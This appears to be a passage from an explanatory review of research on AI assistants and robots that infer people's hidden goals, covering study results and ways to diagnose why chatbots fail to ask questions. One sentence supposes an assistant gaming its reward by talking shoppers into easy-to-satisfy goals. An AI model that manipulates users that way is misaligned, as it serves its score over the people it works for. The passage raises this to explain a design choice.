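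In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models gave most of the scores, and in a small check on the shopping and household tasks, human raters ranked the methods in largely the same order. GOOD also scored far higher on how easily a judge could trace its actions to its beliefs about goals, but inevitably so, because the other assistants displayed none.

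An assistant trained in this game to maximise the number of current goals it satisfies would be rewarded for talking the shopper into goals that are easy to satisfy, as it would be under the real-time objective for changing goals. GOOD currently avoids this problem because it prompts a language model to choose suitable actions instead of training it on the reward.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) applies similar ideas to a robot arm. A person and the robot built a structure from nine pieces, and each saw only a flat picture of how it should look from their own side. The researchers model this as a decentralised POMDP, in which several decision-makers share a reward but have different information. For each picture the person might have, a language model predicts what she would do and compares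 this with what she did. Ordinary code then checks that the robot's next move is physically possible.

Five graduate students tried three versions of the robot:

| Robot | Average steps | Trust afterwards (68.6 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a belief about the person's picture | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without that belief | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Policy from reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 57.1 |

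All five people finished with the first two robots, but four gave up on the third. With so few people, the difference between the first two could easily be chance. The third robot's failure is more informative, because its policy's good results with a familiar partner were a poor guide to how it would work with a new one. In simulation, two such policies completed all ten builds together in five steps on average, but when one worked with a language-model planner, the pair completed none.

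### Telling a wrong model from poor data

If a chatbot never asks questions, the cause may be the one-step model or a lack of good questions in the training data. A developer should first check whether any comparison shown to raters included a question as one of the two replies. If none did, the data alone could explain the failure.

She can then show raters the same pairs of replies, first alone and then with the rest of each conversation. In the parcel example, raters would prefer asking to the path in 8% of comparisons when they see the replies alone and in 71% when they also see the delivery that follows. A reversal like this shows that the raters are competent and that the one-step setup hides what they need to see. If they reject the question both times, it may be a bad question.

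The next test is to train two assistants with the same prompts, judges, starting model and amount of training, varying only whether later turns count. The document experiment by Wu and colleagues comes close. The comparison by Suh and colleagues does not, because its single-turn assistant learned from real conversations and the others from simulated ones.

Where the failures occur also helps show whether poor data or a one-step model is causing them. Poor data should cause mistakes even on complete requests, such as "take this parcel by the path", while a one-step model should cause mistakes mostly where the request is ambiguous or the result appears late. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind should reduce errors that come from having too few, but it will only make a one-step learner more certain that questions are bad replies.

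Multi-turn training may fail to help because the simulated user was too unlike a real one, so the one-step model may still be the problem. Testing the assistant with other simulated users can reveal such a mismatch, as with the Minecraft assistants. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with the simplest role-played user scored 88.5 with that user but only 72.9 with the realistic one.
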